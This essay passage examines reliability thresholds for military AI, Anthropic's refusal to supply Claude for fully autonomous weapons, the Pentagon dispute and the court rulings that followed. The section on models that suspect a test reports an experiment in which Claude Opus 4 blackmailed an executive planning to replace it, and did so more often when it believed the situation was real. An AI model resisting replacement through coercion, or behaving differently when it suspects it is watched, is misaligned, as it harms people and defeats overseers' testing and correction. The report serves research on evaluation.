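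A numerical limit can also be more precise than the evidence behind it. The Drell panel pointed out that nobody could confirm that a warhead met the one-in-a-million limit in every kind of accident. If the Pentagon set the same limit for a targeting model, a developer might meet it on paper by choosing easy test images, or by counting errors per image when each attack involves thousands of images. An experienced reviewer could catch such tricks and consider things that no error rate includes, such as how quickly an operator can stop the weapon.

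In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that military AI has not undergone the safety engineering required of other dangerous systems. They point out that Cold War risk analysis established risk thresholds that society came to accept for nuclear and other critical systems. AI has no agreed thresholds, and in their view AI developers have filled the gap with weaker standards of their own, which they justify by invoking an arms race.

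In an introduction to its work on military AI, the AI Now Institute argues that without enforceable thresholds, people with an interest in selling or using a system end up deciding how much risk is tolerable. Nobody independent can check their decision, because companies keep their models secret and armed forces keep the uses secret. The institute adds that evaluators tend to test a model in general, while safety engineers test a specific claim about a specific use. It concludes that there is strong evidence for a moratorium on military AI until someone can provide adequate assurance.

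Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests and compliance with MIL-STD-882, which calls for its most rigorous analysis when autonomous software could kill. On paper, then, the claim that military AI escapes safety engineering is too strong for US weapons. But the Navy engineers' own account supports much of the criticism, because the prescribed analysis doesn't work on neural networks and the recommended solution is to add a person and grade the software as less critical. Software that only proposes targets may fall outside the directive.

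The call for a moratorium is harder to defend. A moratorium would cover AI that checks for outdated target records like the one at Minab, as well as AI that selects targets. The case for it also rests on the lack of evidence about the models, although there is little evidence about the error rates of the people they would assist.

The case for requiring thresholds is stronger, because the case for relying on official judgement rules out only a single threshold for every weapon. Fuze review boards use considerable judgement, but they apply it to a published limit, and developers must explain any exception they want. Directive 3000.09 currently allows the three officials to approve a weapon without recording an error rate. They could instead record the error rate they accepted for each weapon, what they counted as an error and the conditions in which the figure holds. Much of that record might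 have to stay secret, but congressional committees and Pentagon auditors with the right clearances could still compare it with the weapon's performance in use.

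## Anthropic's refusal to supply AI for fully autonomous weapons

Officials can approve an autonomous weapon without recording an error rate, but they still need a company willing to supply the model. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the most advanced AI was "simply not reliable enough". The Pentagon then excluded the company from its supply chain. Two courts have since ruled on the exclusion, but neither had to decide whether Amodei was right about reliability.

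### The two restrictions

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 their terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the military used the model.

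In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until the 27th to accept. If he refused, the Pentagon would either label Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

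On 26 February, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused to supply AI for fully autonomous weapons, but he did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle. He called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital, and wrote that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical" to national defence once they were reliable and had proper guardrails.

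The weapons restriction was narrow, because Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans "out of the loop entirely". The restriction therefore allowed Claude's use in Maven during the Iran campaign, since commanders approved the strikes. It would not have prevented a mistake like the one at Minab, where people approved an attack on the wrong building. It is unclear whether the restriction covered a weapon that fires by itself while an operator watches, which Directive 3000.09 counts as autonomous.

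### What "not reliable enough" means

Amodei's statement gives no error rate, unit or test result. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit on 9 March, suggests that this is because the company had "never tested Claude for those uses".

Its evidence was more general. Language models sometimes "hallucinate", or confidently give false information. They also choose their words partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question, which makes testing harder. Conventional software that handles an image correctly once will normally do so every time, but if a language model mislabels a particular image of a bus one time in fifty, a tester who tries that image once will probably not see the error.

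The lack of tests is a good reason to keep a model out of a weapon. The Drell panel wanted advocates of a nuclear weapon to prove that it is safe, and under the same rule Anthropic would not have to prove that Claude is dangerous. But the public evidence supports only the claim that nobody has shown such models to be reliable enough, not the stronger claim that they are not reliable enough.

The statement also implies two different standards. Amodei writes that fully autonomous weapons cannot be relied on for the "critical judgment" that professional troops show every day. That suggests judging the weapons against soldiers, which an army could partly do by giving soldiers and a model the same recorded cases. He also writes that Anthropic will not knowingly provide a product that "puts America's warfighters and civilians at risk". Taken literally, this would rule out any weapon, since every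 weapon carries some risk.

Anthropic seems willing to reconsider its refusal. It says in its complaint that Claude cannot do this work responsibly "at least at present", and Amodei says the Pentagon did not accept his offer of joint research to improve reliability. But his statement does not specify what result would be good enough, so Pentagon engineers could work on the problem for years without knowing whether they had met the company's condition.

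### The Pentagon's answer

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon’s Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards*. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and would not let any company dictate its operational decisions. On this account, the two sides disagreed about who should decide how the military could use Claude, and the Pentagon had no particular autonomous weapon in mind.

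There is a strong case for leaving the decision to the Pentagon. Although a supplier knows how it trained a model, the military knows the likely targets, the enemy's tricks and the consequences of having no weapon. The Pentagon and its cloud providers already test each new version of Claude before approving it, using prompts that imitate real tasks. Anthropic does not run those tests and cannot see the prompts that the military later sends, so it is badly placed to judge how reliable Claude is in military use. Elected leaders, unlike company executives, also answer to the public for military decisions. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made this argument when he wrote that military authority belongs to the President and the department, "not a tech company" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*).

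A supplier's veto could also be dangerous in an emergency. In December 2025 Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, asked Amodei about a hypothetical hypersonic missile attack on the United States that Claude could help stop. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Amodei's answer outraged Michael. Michael later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. If so, the missiles might well have struck before the Pentagon got permission.

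By late February, Anthropic was saying that the military could use its AI for missile defence. But an exception for defence would not have satisfied Michael. He had told Amodei by email that the Pentagon does not distinguish between defensive and offensive weapons, according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026).

The military had also come to depend on Claude. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) describes how defence leaders realised that Anthropic was indispensable and saw the risk of losing access. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that a supplier creates uncertainty in military operations if it reserves control over lawful uses of a critical product.

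These are good reasons for the Pentagon to have the final say on whether a weapon is ready, but weaker reasons for it to demand that a supplier permit every lawful use, because a model may be unreliable even when its use is lawful. No published US rule limits how often a weapon may attack the wrong target, so under an "all lawful uses" contract, protection against an unreliable model depends on the Pentagon's own testing.

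In fuze engineering, a review board decides whether a fuze is safe enough, but the developer has to provide evidence for each application. If the Pentagon followed that practice, it could judge Claude's readiness for itself without requiring Anthropic to license a use the company had never tested. The Pentagon could also buy from another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help with the transition.

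### What other suppliers accepted

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Companies that have signed since have presumably accepted it. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. That deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. He was writing about a competitor, so his opinion is weak evidence about how well the safeguard works.

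By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Hegseth had told Amodei that other suppliers never raised Anthropic's concerns. Some employees of OpenAI and Google evidently shared those concerns, since they filed, in a personal capacity, a brief supporting Anthropic.

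A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" leaves the customer to judge whether its model is reliable enough for each use. The rivals' agreement therefore shows that they found the Pentagon's terms commercially acceptable, but it isn't evidence against Amodei's claim.

### The supply-chain designation and the courts

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws on 3 March, and Anthropic challenged the use of each law in a different court.

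| Law | What counts as a risk | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Section 3252, from 2010 | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | On 27 August a California district court set the designation aside |
| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, from 2018 | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function | On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation by two votes to one |

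Michael had justified the designation in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, that the model's performance might "drift", and that the Pentagon would be operating a "black box". Judge Lin, who heard the California case, found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model. If so, replacing Claude with a rival's model would not reduce the black-box risk.

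Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority held instead that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. It also held that the 2018 law does not require the supplier to have a bad motive. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have no remote "kill switch", but noted that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions for ever. New versions also create a problem for reliability evidence, because test results for one version may not apply to the next.

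Judge Henderson, dissenting, warned that Anthropic's successor would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. That pressure could make weapons less safe, because suppliers often know the most about how their models fail, and a supplier that fears exclusion has a reason to withhold its doubts. Under the majority's reasoning, a company may still voice such doubts in public, but it takes a serious risk by writing them into a contract as limits on use.

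On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, still treated the request as undecided on 20 November and thought the court would probably grant it. The designation under the 2018 law remained in force. In September, officials expected to move all classified work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Palantir's technology chief has since said that the Pentagon has replaced them. The military therefore might not resume using Claude even if Anthropic ultimately wins the case.

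### How often language models guess

Amodei was writing about the models of February 2026, and companies have released much stronger ones since. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a benchmark from 2025 whose results are therefore poor evidence about current models. Leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of its short factual questions. When asked about things that do not exist, models invented an answer up to 94 per cent of the time.

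Guessing matters in a weapon because a model should flag any vehicle it cannot identify. Suppose a model cannot identify one vehicle in 100. If it guessed at half of those, it would be guessing at about one vehicle in 200. If it guessed at only 5 per cent of them, the rate would be about one in 2,000, which is still 500 times higher than one in a million. Wrongful attacks would be rarer than guesses, because not every wrong guess would be "launcher". A model that often gives no answer will also miss more real launchers.

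HalluLens scores vary widely, which suggests that "frontier AI systems" differ too much for one verdict to cover them all. However, answering factual questions from memory is very different from identifying a truck in a video, so none of these percentages can serve as an error rate for targeting.

### When a model suspects a test

Language models can also notice signs that they are being tested, and one experiment suggests that they can behave differently when they suspect a test. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 control of a fictional company's email and an opportunity to blackmail an executive who planned to replace it. The model blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was in a test. The researchers did not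 assign these beliefs at random, so the comparison doesn't prove that suspicion caused the better behaviour.

If suspicion does improve behaviour, good test results are weaker evidence about real use, because the tests no longer resemble it. Suppose a model suspects a test in 90 per cent of trials but never in use, and behaves perfectly whenever it suspects one. Of 3,000 trials without a failure, only the 300 in which it suspected nothing are informative. By the 3/n rule, those 300 support an upper limit of one failure in 100, instead of the one in 1,000 that all 3,000 would support. More trials of the same kind would lower the limit only slowly, since nine in ten would be uninformative.

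That is a worst case, because a model that considers whether it is being tested may not have concluded that it is, and if it is just as suspicious in real use, it may behave just as well there.

The blackmail experiment also concerns only what a model chooses to do. There is much less reason to think that a model would get worse at recognising buses if it believed they were real. The problem is most serious for a model that plans an attack or decides whether to obey an order to stop. The Pentagon tests Claude with prompts that imitate real tasks, which a model might recognise as tests. Records of Claude's behaviour in military work would be better evidence, but only the Pentagon and its contractors can collect them.

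### Small image recognisers

The learned component in a weapon is more often a small image recogniser, trained for one task such as finding vehicles in video. Much of the argument about Claude does not apply to it. It can't detect that it is being tested and behave better as a result. It normally gives the same output for the same image. It has few possible outputs, so testers can list the kinds of error in advance and count them. The operational profile is much harder even to describe for a general-purpose model that reads messages, looks at images and operates other software.

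Kane and Chaudhry make a related distinction between narrow systems, which do one task and stay fixed, and generative models, which do many tasks and change constantly. But according to Judge Lin's order, an installed copy of Claude also stays fixed until the Pentagon replaces it with a new version. A recogniser that engineers retrain every week may change more often.

A recogniser can be easier to test and still be unreliable. It can also output a guess, unless its designers add a way for it to return no answer, and it remains vulnerable to bad weather, unfamiliar vehicles and deliberate deception. Amodei's statement about frontier models is not evidence of how often such a recogniser fails. Measuring that requires testing the recogniser used in the weapon.

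His point about human judgement applies more strongly to small recognisers than to Claude. A recogniser trained only to label vehicles cannot infer that a bus beside a damaged hospital is probably evacuating patients. A general-purpose model might, and a designer could use one to check the recogniser's targets for such signs. Testers could measure the recogniser's errors fairly well, but would have much more trouble estimating how often the general-purpose model would detect the patients.
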